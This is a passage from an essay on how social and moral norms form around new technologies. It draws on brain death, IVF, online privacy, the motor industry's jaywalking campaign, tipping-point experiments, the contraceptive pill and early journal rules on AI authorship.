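The lag therefore differs for each flow. For posts meant for friends, it was fairly short. The December 2009 change was a clear hard case, the FTC responded within two years, and the GDPR's rule applied across the EU by 2018. Tracking and inference have had rules since 1995 but, unless resignation counts, still lack broad acceptance.

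The settled norms mostly concern recipients people can picture, such as a stranger, an employer or the buyer of a bag of flour. Roberson found out how her portrait had been used when she saw it in a neighbour's house, but someone whose photograph has helped to train a model will probably never find out.

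## Who shaped the norms, and whether acceptance shows they are good

Far more people live under the rules on brain death, embryos and personal data than helped make them. They may accept those rules because they have examined them and agree, or because somebody with an interest in the outcome made the alternatives hard to see or use.

### How a new norm spreads

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the best-known account of how norm entrepreneurs, such as Henry Beecher in the case of brain death, get a new norm accepted. It divides the life of a norm between states into three stages. In the first, emergence, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade a critical mass of states to adopt the norm. The tipping point usually comes once at least a third of states have done so. In the second stage, the "cascade", other states follow because they want to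 conform, look legitimate or think well of themselves. In the last, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

Votes for women followed this pattern. Only 20 countries gave women the vote from 1848, the year of the Seneca Falls women's rights convention, to 1930, but about 48 more did so in the next 20 years. Before 1930, no country did so without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but later adopters often faced no such pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to predict it, and many norms never reach a tipping point.

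Norm entrepreneurs work largely through language. They name a problem, or create one by naming it, and if the name catches on, it changes how people see the issue. They also have to compete with older norms. Henry Dunant, the Geneva banker behind the Red Cross, had to win over commanders who treated captured medical staff as spoils of war. The argument over frozen embryos also drew on older beliefs about property and persons.

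### Who had influence in the three cases

| Case | Most influence | Largely absent |
|---|---|---|
| Brain death | Doctors, lawyers who drafted model statutes, and a federal commission | Patients' families and the wider public |
| IVF | In Britain, a government committee, Parliament and medical bodies; in the United States, clinics, their patients and state courts | People conceived by IVF, the oldest of whom was 12 when Britain passed its law |
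| Privacy after the internet | Companies that set the defaults, then regulators and data protection specialists | Ordinary users, who could change a setting but not decide which settings existed |

Churches had less effect than one might expect. Pius XII left the definition of death to doctors, and most American Catholics favoured IVF in 1978 even though their Church condemned it. The most influential groups were often those whose work depended on settling the question, such as transplant surgeons, fertility doctors and internet companies. They knew the subject best, but they also had an interest in which norms were accepted.

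### How the street became a place for cars

That mixture of knowledge and interest is easiest to see in the arrival of the car in American cities. Around 1910, people walked in the street, sold goods from carts in it and let their children play in it. In *Street Rivals*, the historian Peter Norton (2007) shows that most people, including many motorists, thought a driver who went faster than the older traffic was alone responsible for any harm. A Chicago judge ruled in 1913 that the streets "belong to the city, not to the automobilists", and juries tended to side with pedestrians. In 1906 the median state speed limit for city driving was ten miles an hour. This was a problem for car sellers, because speed was a large part of what made cars worth buying.

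Traffic accidents killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. In cities, about three in four of the dead were pedestrians. Bereaved parents dedicated public monuments to children killed in the street, and cartoonists drew the car as the Grim Reaper.

Kansas City, Missouri, had tried early on to keep pedestrians out of the way. KCUR's *Kansas City invented the crime of ‘jaywalking’* (2026), a history by the local public radio station, describes a 1911 ordinance that forbade people to cross except at regulated crossings, with fines of $5 to $50. Boston and Minneapolis had older restrictions, but nobody really enforced them. Part of the motive in Kansas City was liability, because automobile clubs, which represented drivers, insurers and dealers, worried that courts would hold a driver responsible for hitting anyone who was entitled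 to be in the road. Police made the first arrest in January 1912, but residents did not yet share the norm behind the rule. Many pedestrians told officers to stand aside, some women struck them with parasols, and the police relaxed enforcement.

The word "jaywalker" was already in use. A "jay" was a country bumpkin. Merriam-Webster's *Why Jaywalking is Called Jaywalking* explains that people modelled the word on the slightly older "jay-driver", someone who drove on the wrong side of the road. At first pedestrians used "jaywalker" for other pedestrians who got in their way on the pavement, but by 1913 it more often meant someone who wandered across the street without regard to traffic. When New York's police commissioner applied it in 1915 to anyone who crossed in the middle of a block, the New York Times called it "a truly shocking name".

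City safety campaigns spread the new meaning. They had often blamed drivers, with parade floats that showed cars as demons, but motoring groups and some safety reformers increasingly used them to mock pedestrians. In San Francisco in 1920, organisers pulled people into mock outdoor courtrooms and lectured them in front of a crowd. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, in 1921, Boy Scouts handed out cards with the message that cutting corners had been acceptable when traffic was horse-drawn, but "conditions have changed!" At a New York parade, a Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown playing a jaywalker.

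Some pedestrians resisted. One Michigan couple collected about 15 of the Scouts' cards by crossing everywhere except at the crossings. Others revived the insult "jay driver", but it didn't catch on. Norton thinks this was partly because it had no backer as powerful as "motordom", the name that manufacturers, dealers and motoring clubs gave themselves.

A vote in Cincinnati seriously threatened the product motordom was selling and convinced motordom that it had to do more. In 1923, 42,000 people there, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for an ordinance requiring every car to have a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. The local car trade paid for a large campaign against the ordinance, and voters rejected it by seven to one.

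The next year the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, set up a free accident news service. Newspapers filled in its forms and sent them back. The Chamber then decided who was to blame and supplied statistics for the papers to print. Before any forms had come back, George Graham, the manufacturer behind the scheme, said that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents. Norton counted 124 articles using some form of "jaywalker" in five large newspapers in 1924, compared with 119 in all the years up to 1922. That November Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, wrote that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents. He suspected that this was a "smoke screen" for motordom's failings.

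Los Angeles showed other cities how to make a pedestrian rule work. Paul Hoffman, Studebaker's top salesman in the region, led a traffic commission there. In 1924 the commission hired Miller McClintock, a doctoral student at Harvard, who drafted a new ordinance. The council passed it over the mayor's veto, according to KCUR, and it took effect in January 1925. It required pedestrians on downtown streets to keep to the crossings and obey the signals.

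The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while the club ran a publicity campaign, which included nightly talks on every local radio station for a week. Police then blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, and most "grinned sheepishly" and went back to the kerb in front of an amused crowd. Using whistles instead of fines also kept cases away from judges, who might have upheld pedestrians' old rights. By the following winter the police were arresting jaywalkers, and the ordinance became a model for cities across the country.

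The American Automobile Association led the teaching of road safety in schools. In 1925, as 1,300 Detroit schoolchildren watched, a jury of pupils convicted a 12-year-old of jaywalking and sentenced the child to a week of washing blackboards. Norton concludes that by 1930 most people agreed, willingly or not, that busy streets were for vehicles except at crossings. Many still crossed wherever they thought it was safe.

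Most of this fits Finnemore and Sikkink's stages. Motoring groups redefined a word, cities copied Los Angeles, and schools taught children to take the new norm for granted. But Finnemore and Sikkink expect a new norm to begin with persuasion, whereas the motoring groups relied heavily on ridicule, backed by the danger of the cars.

### How much the campaign caused

Historians disagree about how much of the change motordom caused. Scott Bottles, who studied Los Angeles, argued that Americans preferred driving to mass transport and that cities changed to suit them. Clay McShane gave more weight to city planners, who wanted to rebuild cities around the car. Norton responds that nobody could rebuild the street for cars while most people still thought it belonged to everyone.

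Norton's sources show what motordom did and intended more clearly than what effect it had. He acknowledges he cannot prove that car advertising determined what the Los Angeles Times or the Cincinnati Enquirer printed, and that the Los Angeles coverage may have reflected what readers already felt. E. B. Lefferts, who ran the Los Angeles campaign, admitted that pedestrian control was not hard to sell to a "motor-minded" population. Cincinnati's voters also rejected the speed device before either the news service or the Los Angeles ordinance existed.

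Pedestrians may have given way simply because they were afraid. *Controlling walking in Stockholm during the inter-war period* (Emanuel, 2019) cites a study by Tomás Errázuriz of Santiago, Chile, where the authorities largely failed to control pedestrians through decrees and education between 1900 and 1930. Errázuriz thinks people there gave way mainly because they feared for their lives.

Motorists in Stockholm, which Emanuel studied directly, wanted much the same as American motorists but got less. The city council repeatedly refused to fine pedestrians in the 1920s. The chief of police, Gustaf Hårleman, favoured such fines, but he also proposed a lower speed limit and reminded his officers to help people across the road. But motoring groups defeated his proposal that drivers give way to pedestrians crossing in the middle of a block. Sweden also had its own insult for pedestrians, "giddy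 geese", and held safety weeks in the 1930s.

In Stockholm, official blame shifted from pedestrians to drivers, the opposite of the shift in the American press. The city's accident reports attributed 85% of collisions between cars and pedestrians to the pedestrian in 1914, but 70% to the driver in 1927. Even so, the authorities came to treat pedestrians as traffic, which had to cross at set places and times. Emanuel and Hilliard (2025), in *Capturing the Socio‐Spatiality of Walking*, found that as car use grew in the city, pedestrians moved from the roadway to the pavement and far fewer children were out in the streets.

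Fast cars would probably have forced most people out of the roadway even without a campaign. The American campaign seems to have had more effect on who was blamed for a death and how readily people came to see crossing the street as an offence.

### What acceptance can prove

Few people now question that busy streets are for cars, but that doesn't show the change was good. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) distinguish social morality, meaning what people believe to be good or right and how they act on it, from ideal morality, meaning what really is good or right. Whether people accept a norm is a fact about social morality. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that norms of racial superiority and divine right were once powerful because some people believed in them, while others thought them obvious or inevitable, or had no choice. People stop arguing about a norm,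 good or bad, once they have fully internalised it.

Surveys suggest that people judge cars more leniently than other things. Walker, Tapp and Davis, in *Motonormativity*, asked 2,157 British adults to rate either statements about driving or matching statements about something else, and found that the change of subject could radically alter the answers. Goddard (2024), in *Windshield Bias, Car Brain, Motornormativity*, repeated the study with 403 American adults. Nearly 94% agreed that people should not smoke in crowded areas where others have to breathe the smoke, but fewer than 20% agreed that people should not drive in crowded areas where others have to breathe the fumes. Three-quarters said that anyone who drives has to accept the risk of serious injury, but only about a third said the same of anyone who works.

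Part of this difference is reasonable, because many people need to drive and nobody needs to smoke in a crowd. But many of them need to drive because planners laid out their cities for cars. It is hard to tell how much of their tolerance is habit and how much they would defend if they thought about it.

### Adaptive preferences

Contentment can mislead when people have stopped wanting something because they cannot have it, usually without noticing why. The social theorist Jon Elster called this an adaptive preference in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour. He distinguished adaptive preferences from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from learning, in which someone tries both options and comes to prefer one.

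The distinction matters to anyone who judges an arrangement by whether people are content with it. By that standard, taking an option away does no lasting harm once people stop missing it, as with children who don't ask to play in the street because they never have.

Elster also warned against assuming that whoever benefits from people's resignation must have caused it. Motordom gained when parents kept their children indoors, but many parents may have done so because they had seen the traffic.

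People endorse a norm if they accept it for reasons they would stand by after learning about the alternatives. They are merely habituated if they accept it because they are used to it. Four questions help to tell the two apart:

- Would people still accept the norm if they knew how it arose?
- Could they have refused it?
- Did those who bore the cost have a say?
- Can people still reverse it?

The question about origins draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams's argument that people's acceptance of a power cannot justify it if that power produced the acceptance. The question about refusal comes from Elster's point that necessity did not shape a person's wish if they were free to choose otherwise. Asking who bore the burdens guards against counting only the approval of those who gained. Acceptance also means more if people can later reverse their choice. A "no" to any of these questions makes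 acceptance weaker evidence that a norm is good, but does not show that the norm is bad.

Many people who learned the history of jaywalking, including the clown and the accident forms, would probably still want pedestrians to wait at the lights, because a fast car can kill. But that reason applies only if cars are allowed to go fast, and people might reconsider the wider norm that drivers may go fast in a city and everyone else must keep clear. Researchers could test this by telling half of a survey's respondents the history before asking all of them about both norms.

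Cincinnati voters had a real chance to reject fast cars and chose not to, though only after one side had paid for a very large campaign. Pedestrians had less choice. The Los Angeles ordinance let downtown pedestrians stop traffic by raising a hand where there was no signal. The Los Angeles Times remarked that nobody was hurt, because "no pedestrian believed" that the cars would stop.

The people who gave up the most had little say in the new norms. Pedestrians could vote and write to newspapers, and some judges and officials sided with them. But motoring groups dominated the commission behind the Los Angeles ordinance, and the children who could no longer play in the street had no vote. In Stockholm, motorists had representatives on the bodies that settled traffic questions in the 1930s, while pedestrians had no organisation of their own.

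The rule has been easier to reverse than the physical changes to the city, such as the loss of streetcars and the greater distance between homes and shops. Kansas City kept a version of its ordinance for more than a century, until protests against racial profiling after George Floyd's death led city leaders to reconsider it because of its present effects rather than its origins.

Among the three main cases, acceptance of IVF is the best evidence of endorsement, because couples can decline the treatment. People who regard an embryo as a person will object, though, that the one harmed has no say. Acceptance of brain death is weaker evidence, because most families cannot refuse the rule and many people do not know that surgeons take organs while the donor's heart is still beating. Acceptance of online tracking is the weakest, because people could often refuse it only by giving up a service,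 and few understood what they had agreed to.

### Norms with interested authors

These questions could be used unfairly, since somebody gained from almost every norm we have. Suffragists campaigned for votes they would cast themselves, and they first had to persuade many other women that voting was in their interest. Kansas's brain-death statute protected transplant surgeons, but it also answered a question that doctors and families faced. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

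The older norm of the shared street also favored one group, since it suited people on foot better than people in cars, and cities had already let electric streetcars run through the crowd at some risk to pedestrians. Motordom's motives were not always purely selfish. The automobile club in Los Angeles proposed a bond issue to build tunnels so that children could walk to school under the road. Lefferts said that the tunnels protected children and sped up traffic, and there is no reason to think he was insincere about either.

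Whether a norm's promoters stood to gain from it matters most when the main argument for the norm is that people accept it. If motordom produced much of the agreement that streets are for cars, that agreement gives us little reason to think the norm was right. But any separate argument for a norm should be judged on its merits, whoever first promoted the norm.

Pedestrians have good reason to wait at a signal at a busy junction, because they and drivers both need to know whose turn it is. The argument that people who cross elsewhere are reckless is weaker. In the 1930s one Stockholm pedestrian explained that the safest place to cross was in the middle of a block, where he could see traffic from both directions and no car could turn into him from the side. Emanuel found that many pedestrians broke the rules for similar reasons, while motorists and officials blamed bad manners.

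## What makes norms form quickly or slowly

Norms about a single technology can form at very different speeds. Americans soon accepted IVF itself but are still divided over spare embryos. The table therefore splits both IVF and online privacy into separate questions, and gives the same four kinds of dates for each question as for the home pregnancy test.

| Question | Technical possibility | First hard case | First authoritative rule | Broad acceptance |
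|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a patient dead once the brain has stopped? (United States) | Early 1950s | 1955 | 1968 | By the 1980s among doctors and legislators, incomplete among families |
| May married couples use IVF? | 1969 | 1978 | 1990 in Britain, none nationally in the United States | 1978 in the United States |
| What may people do with spare embryos? | Early 1980s | Early 1980s | 1990 in Britain, 1992 in Tennessee | Not reached in the United States |
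| May a site show strangers what users meant for friends? | 2004 | 2009 | 2011 | About 2018 |
| May companies track people and infer things about them? | 1990s | No clear date | 1995 in the European Union | Not reached |

The measured lag depends heavily on which dates one picks. One could argue that societies adapt quickly by citing the two weeks between Louise Brown's birth and Gallup's poll, or that they adapt slowly by citing the families who still reject brain death more than 70 years after C. Miller Fisher's patients in 1955. The lag for brain death alone is 13 years if it ends with the Harvard criteria, 25 if it ends with the Uniform Act, and still open if families have to agree.

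The time from hard case to rule varied less than the time to acceptance. Rules took 13 years for brain death, 12 for IVF in Britain, four for the pregnancy test and two for posts meant for friends. Acceptance took anything from days to more than four decades, and it did not reliably follow the rule. Different factors may therefore speed up rules and acceptance.

### Few decision-makers or many

A small group can usually agree on a rule faster than a whole population can. Spelling is a good test of this because old books show when writers changed. *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (2018) tracked 23 Spanish words whose spelling the Royal Spanish Academy had changed, and found that writers soon dropped the old forms. When an informal institution promoted a new form, the change was more gradual and its pace varied by word. But spelling is an easy case, since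 few people object to a new spelling on moral grounds.

For the same reason, doctors and a few lawyers could settle the criteria for brain death among themselves. A few people also wrote Kansas City's 1911 ordinance on crossing the street, but it could work only if every pedestrian obeyed it, and pedestrians didn't. A rule can be made faster when few people decide it, but it is accepted faster only if those same people have to apply it.

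A rule can also change what people think. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) cites a natural experiment by Ofosu and colleagues (2019), based on American states legalising same-sex marriage at different times. Bias against gay people fell faster in a state after it legalised same-sex marriage. But bias rose in states that never legalised it themselves and had to accept the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling. People may take a law as a sign of what their neighbours think, and a ruling from outside the state is poor evidence of that.

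### Visible benefits and familiar norms

People accepted IVF quickly partly because it offered something many already wanted, a baby. Genetic modification allows a rough comparison. In 1982 the US Food and Drug Administration approved insulin made by genetically modified bacteria, and people with diabetes took it up with little controversy. The modified crops that reached farms in the 1990s met fierce opposition. They mostly helped farmers control weeds and insects, while shoppers got much the same food at about the same price. The comparison is imperfect because patients get insulin from a doctor they trust and people have strong feelings about food, but the difference in benefit very likely mattered too.

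Quick acceptance of this kind can later be reversed. Danaher and Sætra suggest that technology may tend to reduce the immediate drawbacks of a choice and increase the drawbacks that appear later. Cheap long-haul flights had an obvious benefit from the start, and some people began to think it wrong to take several a year only after they understood the effect on the climate. Attitudes to nuclear power may be moving the other way, as climate change makes its risks look more tolerable.

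Norms also form faster when people can extend a familiar one, as when they apply the rule about private letters to chatbot conversations. But if the familiar norm doesn't fit, people may quickly settle on a rule that doesn't address what is new about the situation.

### Six mechanisms

Danaher and Sætra list six ways technology changes moral beliefs and practices. Their examples suggest which changes can be fast, although the list isn't ranked by speed.

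| What the technology does | Example | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or removes options | Ventilators keep a body going after the brain has failed | Slow if no existing concept fits the new option |
| Changes the cost of a choice | Contraception cuts the yearly risk of pregnancy from about 85% to under 5% | Fast for behaviour, slower for the norm |
| Makes new relationships possible | People make friends online, or grow attached to robots | Slow, because people must work out what they owe each other |
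| Changes what people expect within a relationship | Email leads colleagues to expect a prompt reply | Fast, often without anyone deciding |
| Shifts power within a relationship | Car buyers compare prices online | Fast if the weaker side can use the technology at once |
| Changes how people see something | Ultrasound shows parents their fetus | Fast for individuals, who may draw opposite conclusions |

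Expectations perhaps change the quickest, because each person only has to adjust to the last few people they dealt with. These changes are also the least deliberate. Nobody proposed that employees should answer email in the evening, but managers came to expect it, and some countries have since passed laws to stop them.

Shifts in power can change norms nearly as fast. Danaher and Sætra describe research by the sociologist Stephen Barley on American car dealers, who used to lie to customers and invent reasons to buy that day. Once customers could compare prices and hang up the phone, sales staff adopted a more honest style without anyone having to persuade them that honesty was right.

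A technology can quickly change how people see something without leading them to agree on a norm. Ultrasound, for example, makes the fetus look like a separate being. People who already thought of it as a child may become more certain of that, while others may come to see it as a patient whom doctors can examine and whose birth the parents can choose to prevent.

### Changing minds or changing generations

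A population's attitudes can shift because people change their minds or because younger people with different views replace older ones. Replacement takes decades, so it matters which of the two usually happens.

The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey tested this in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020). They used overlapping panels from the General Social Survey between 2006 and 2014, each of which interviewed the same Americans three times over four years. An answer that changed between the first and second interviews should stay changed in the third if people had changed their minds, but drift back if they had settled views and just answered a little differently on different days. Across 183 questions, the results fitted settled views better. Lasting change occurred somewhat more often among younger people and on public behaviour and prominent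 issues.

Some norms have changed too fast for generational replacement to explain. In Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors*, the share of Americans who called gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022. About a third of the adult population turned over in that time. For replacement alone to produce a 31-point rise, nearly everyone who died would have had to disapprove and nearly every new adult would have had to approve. That isn't plausible, so many people must have changed their minds.

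Younger generations aren't always more accepting than older ones. *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports Pew Research Center surveys from spring 2025 in which 13% of adults under 30 called using contraceptives morally wrong, compared with 5% of those aged 65 and over. For IVF, the figures were 14% and 7%. Young people may grow out of these views, and a single survey can't show whether they will. But a forecast that younger generations will complete a shift towards acceptance needs evidence about the particular norm.

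Kiley and Vaisey's finding applies less well to new questions. Their respondents had lived with most of the issues for years, whereas many Americans in 1978 had not yet formed an opinion on IVF. When Australian pollsters asked about donating spare embryos, approval rose mainly as undecided people made up their minds. A first opinion can form in weeks and may then be hard to change.

### Tipping points

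Some norms seem to stay stable for years and then change suddenly. Social scientists explain this with tipping points. If people follow a norm because others do, each person who abandons it makes it easier for someone else to do the same, and once a critical share have abandoned it, the rest quickly do too.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) produced such a change on purpose. They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired people at random, and both had to name a face in a photograph. Partners earned money if they typed the same name and lost money if they didn't. Nobody could see the rest of the group, yet each group soon agreed on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

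Each of the five trials had one group in which confederates made up less than 25% of members and one in which they made up at least 25%. In the groups with fewer confederates, on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the end. In every group at or above 25%, most of the other members switched. The largest minority that failed was 21%, and in one trial a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

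Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. Their model puts the threshold higher when people remember more past rounds, though still well below half. Participants also had no attachment to the old name and had good financial reasons to match their partner. When the researchers biased the simulated people towards the old convention, the minority had to be only slightly larger.

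Later work supports the general idea more than the number. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reports typical thresholds of 20–30%, which vary with the setting. In simulations, *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) found that a very small minority can be enough, depending partly on the size of the groups in which people meet.

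Whether a committed minority exceeds the threshold greatly affects how fast a norm forms. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* simulated 1,000 people and measured how long a new behaviour took to catch on. With a committed minority above 25%, it always took fewer than 150 steps. With one below 19%, it still hadn't caught on after 50,000. One society could therefore seem to adapt at once and another never to adapt, even if their committed minorities differed by only a few percentage points.

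In Centola's experiment the old name was as good as the new one. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) studied a norm that had become harmful. The 1,020 students played in 54 small societies, mostly of 20 people, and chose between blue and green in each round. At first everyone earned more from blue. Then, one by one, they began to earn more from green, until all would have been better off switching. But anyone whose colour differed from their partner's paid a penalty, which was larger the more people in the society chose the other colour.

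In their model, the tipping threshold is the share of people who must have switched before it pays everyone else to follow, including those who think their own choice will influence nobody. If *b* is the benefit of the preferred colour and *p* is the maximum penalty, then

threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*b* / *p*)

With a benefit worth 40% of the penalty, the threshold is 30%. Raising the benefit or lowering the penalty reduces it.

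Five of the six societies with a threshold of 23% switched to green, as did all six with a threshold of 30%. None of the six with a threshold of 43% switched, although everyone in them ended up preferring green and knew that the others would too. When participants could set the penalties themselves, they made them too harsh, and only one society in six switched.

Andreoni and colleagues then kept the threshold at 43% and tested other ways to help societies switch. When people could see each other's choices faster, only one society out of six switched, and people made fewer attempts to start a change, probably because they learned sooner that nobody was joining them. A poll in which everyone could state a preference worked in five societies out of six. Faster communication doesn't necessarily make norms change faster, because people need to learn what others want, and they can't tell that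 from others' behavior while everyone is still conforming.

We can learn little from these experiments about the earliest stage of norm formation. The researchers paid participants to prefer one of two clear options, so participants always knew what they wanted. The doctors who first treated ventilated patients had no such clear preferences or options. Tipping explains how a norm can spread quickly once people have something definite to agree on. Moral norms may also be harder to tip, because people who hold a moral norm think it is right whatever others do.

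### The contraceptive pill

Most of these causes applied to the birth control pill. It had an obvious benefit, and it made preventing pregnancy, which people already wanted to do, much easier. Regulators approved it in 1960, but the Supreme Court didn't strike down a ban on contraceptives for married couples until 1965, or extend the right to unmarried people until 1972.

Different people faced different questions about the pill, so no single hard case marks the start of the uncertainty. According to Nickel and colleagues, doctors disagreed about whether family planning clinics or a woman's own physician should have authority over the pill. Teenagers found it hard to decide whether to take it without first deciding what they thought of casual sex. A 1965 article on colleges described students and parents as confused about sexual behaviour and anxious for answers.

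The split between ordinary Catholics and their leaders was clear by 1968, when Pope Paul VI reaffirmed the ban on artificial contraception and many American Catholics ignored him.

Black women had reasons for distrust that white women did not share. White people had controlled Black women's sexuality under slavery, some clinics had coerced or patronised them, and some promoters of birth control had ties to the eugenics movement. That distrust lasted well into the late twentieth century. Some Black nationalist leaders wanted Black families to have more children, so women who wanted the pill had to argue with them too. For these women, whether contraception was acceptable depended partly on who was offering it and why.

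The pill also changed norms that it didn't directly concern. Danaher and Sætra cite the economist Marina Adshade's argument that contraception made sex outside marriage more acceptable, that some unmarried couples then had children because they used no contraception or it failed, and that unmarried parenthood lost some of its stigma as it became more common. Nobody in 1960 could have measured a lag for that norm, because nobody foresaw that the pill would affect it.

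Gallup's *Americans, Including Catholics, Say Birth Control Is Morally OK* (2012) found that 89% of Americans, including 82% of Catholics, called birth control morally acceptable. That was the first year Gallup included birth control in its list of moral issues, so broad acceptance may have come much earlier. The lag from the pill's approval to broad acceptance was at most 52 years and probably a good deal less. Some Catholic institutions were fighting a requirement in the 2010 health care law at the time, but that dispute was largely about who should pay for contraception.

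### Did the norm reopen in 2026?

The share of Gallup respondents who called birth control morally acceptable stayed within two points of 90% until 2025, according to the Biblical Recorder. It fell to 83% in May 2026. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* calls this a record low, though birth control was still the most widely accepted of the 20 behaviours listed.

Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the falls. Gallup interviewed 1,001 adults, and in samples of that size, chance would seldom move a share near 90% by more than about four points between two years. Across 20 questions, chance might produce one false positive, but Gallup found significant falls on five, including gambling, cloning animals and having a baby outside marriage.

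But so many answers moved together that the change may have little to do with birth control. The sample may have included more people with strict views than usual, or Americans may have been in a gloomier mood. Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Moral Values Hits New Low* found that 56% of people in the same survey rated the country's moral values as poor, up 12 points in a year.

The figures by party are also odd. Acceptance of birth control fell by 11 points among independents, who account for much of the overall drop. Their acceptance of divorce fell by 14 points, while Republicans' rose by 12. It is hard to think of an event that would move the two groups so far in opposite directions. Small samples within each group could explain the difference, as could people changing their party label.

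In Axios' *Americans' morals hit a puritanical streak* (2026), Gallup's Megan Brenan said the results might reflect a swing back towards moderation, or "maybe it is a real beginning of something." Another survey would help show which. If the 2027 figure is back near 90%, the fall was probably specific to one sample or year.

A better test would use Pew's question, which lets people say that something is not a moral issue. In 2025, 51% said this about contraceptives, while 40% called them morally acceptable and 8% morally wrong. People who have fully absorbed a norm tend to stop seeing a moral question. If people were starting to question the norm again, that 51% should shrink, even if most of those who began to judge contraceptives still approved of them. Gallup's question offers only two answers, so it can't detect this change.

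Acceptance of birth control looks weaker in one poll, but for now the norm still seems settled. Arnold (2026), in *Gallup poll*, reports that only 11% called birth control morally wrong, and that 79% of Republicans and 92% of Democrats accepted it.

Other norms have clearly gone backwards, so a norm can reach broad acceptance, lose it and reach it again. Acceptance of gay or lesbian relations fell from 71% in 2022 to 64% in 2023, stayed there through 2025, and was 62% in 2026. Almost two-thirds of Americans accepted medical testing on animals in 2001, but fewer than half did by 2025. That decline was steady over more than two decades, so an odd sample can't explain it.

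### The cases that history leaves out

The debates over brain death and IVF are well documented partly because they reached a workable settlement. Nickel and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their three cases because sources and earlier discussion were available, and that this range may be too narrow. Estimates of how long norms take to form will be too short if they are based on famous successes.

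Genetically modified food is a counterexample. The first modified tomato went on sale in the United States in 1994, and most American maize and soya is now modified. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers still grow very little. Scientific bodies have repeatedly found the approved crops as safe to eat as conventional ones. Yet when Pew surveyed 20 countries and territories in 2019 and 2020, a median of 48% called such food unsafe and 13% called it safe. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to treat many gene-edited plants much like conventional ones, while keeping stricter rules for plants with genes from unrelated species. After three decades, the rules still differ between continents, and many of the people who eat the food don't accept it.

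Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from edited embryos. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment within days, and a Chinese court sent him to prison the next year. In a 2020 review, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none explicitly permitted it.

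The norm against heritable gene editing seems to have formed very fast, but it may not be settled. Many scientists object that editing is not yet safe, and the organisers of a 2023 international summit called it unacceptable "at this time". Three professional bodies proposed a ten-year moratorium in 2025, the same year that American start-ups began raising money to develop the technique. Objections based on risk no longer hold once the risk is gone, as critics of IVF discovered in 1978. Other opponents would object even to a safe method, because they think it is wrong to alter future generations at all.

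Opposition to human cloning has been firmer. In Gallup's surveys, 7% of Americans called it morally acceptable in 2001 and 9% did in 2026. If a norm can settle against a technology, a study that counts only accepted technologies will miss some of the norms that form fastest and last longest.

A fair sample would have to come from a list of technologies made before anyone knew how they would turn out. One source is the set of about 750 reports that the Office of Technology Assessment published while it advised the US Congress from 1972 to 1995. A researcher could draw reports at random, note the moral questions in each, and find the four dates for every question in several countries. The sample would include technologies that failed, that governments banned, or that people lost interest in.

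The researcher would also have to include questions that are still unsettled. If norms settled after 10 and 20 years for two questions, but three others were still open after 40, the average for the settled questions would be 15 years, while the median for all five would be more than 40. Medical statisticians have standard methods for the same problem, which arises when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

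Such a sample might not make norm formation look slower overall. Historians also neglect technologies that people accepted without argument, such as the refrigerator. Disputes leave records, so the easiest cases to study are those that caused disputes, often ones that people could resolve.

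## How norms around AI have formed since 2022

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request, raises recent questions whose outcomes are not yet known. Four have developed far enough for their progress to be dated: AI's part in research papers, sexual deepfakes, companion chatbots, and the labelling of AI music and images. A fifth, whether AI systems could have moral standing, has hardly begun to settle.

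### Authors of research papers

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By mid-January 2023, *Nature*'s news team had found at least four papers and preprints that listed it as an author. On 24 January, *Nature* and the other Springer Nature journals announced two rules, reproduced in NISO's *Springer-Nature Sets Policy on Using ChatGPT* (2023). No language model could be an author, because authors are accountable for their work and a model can't be. Researchers who used one also had to document it in the paper. In *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author* (2023), published two days later, the journal *Science* banned AI-generated text and classed any breach as scientific misconduct.

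The rule against AI authors settled quickly. Editors didn't need a new concept for it, because "author" already meant someone who is responsible for the work. *Science* lifted its ban on AI-generated text in November 2023 but still refused AI authors, according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*. In August 2026, Zhang Miao's *When Academic Journals Collectively Set Rules for AI* described at least five Chinese journals issuing AI rules within two weeks, one of which restricted authorship to natural persons. Pennock's *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to systems that carry out research on their own.

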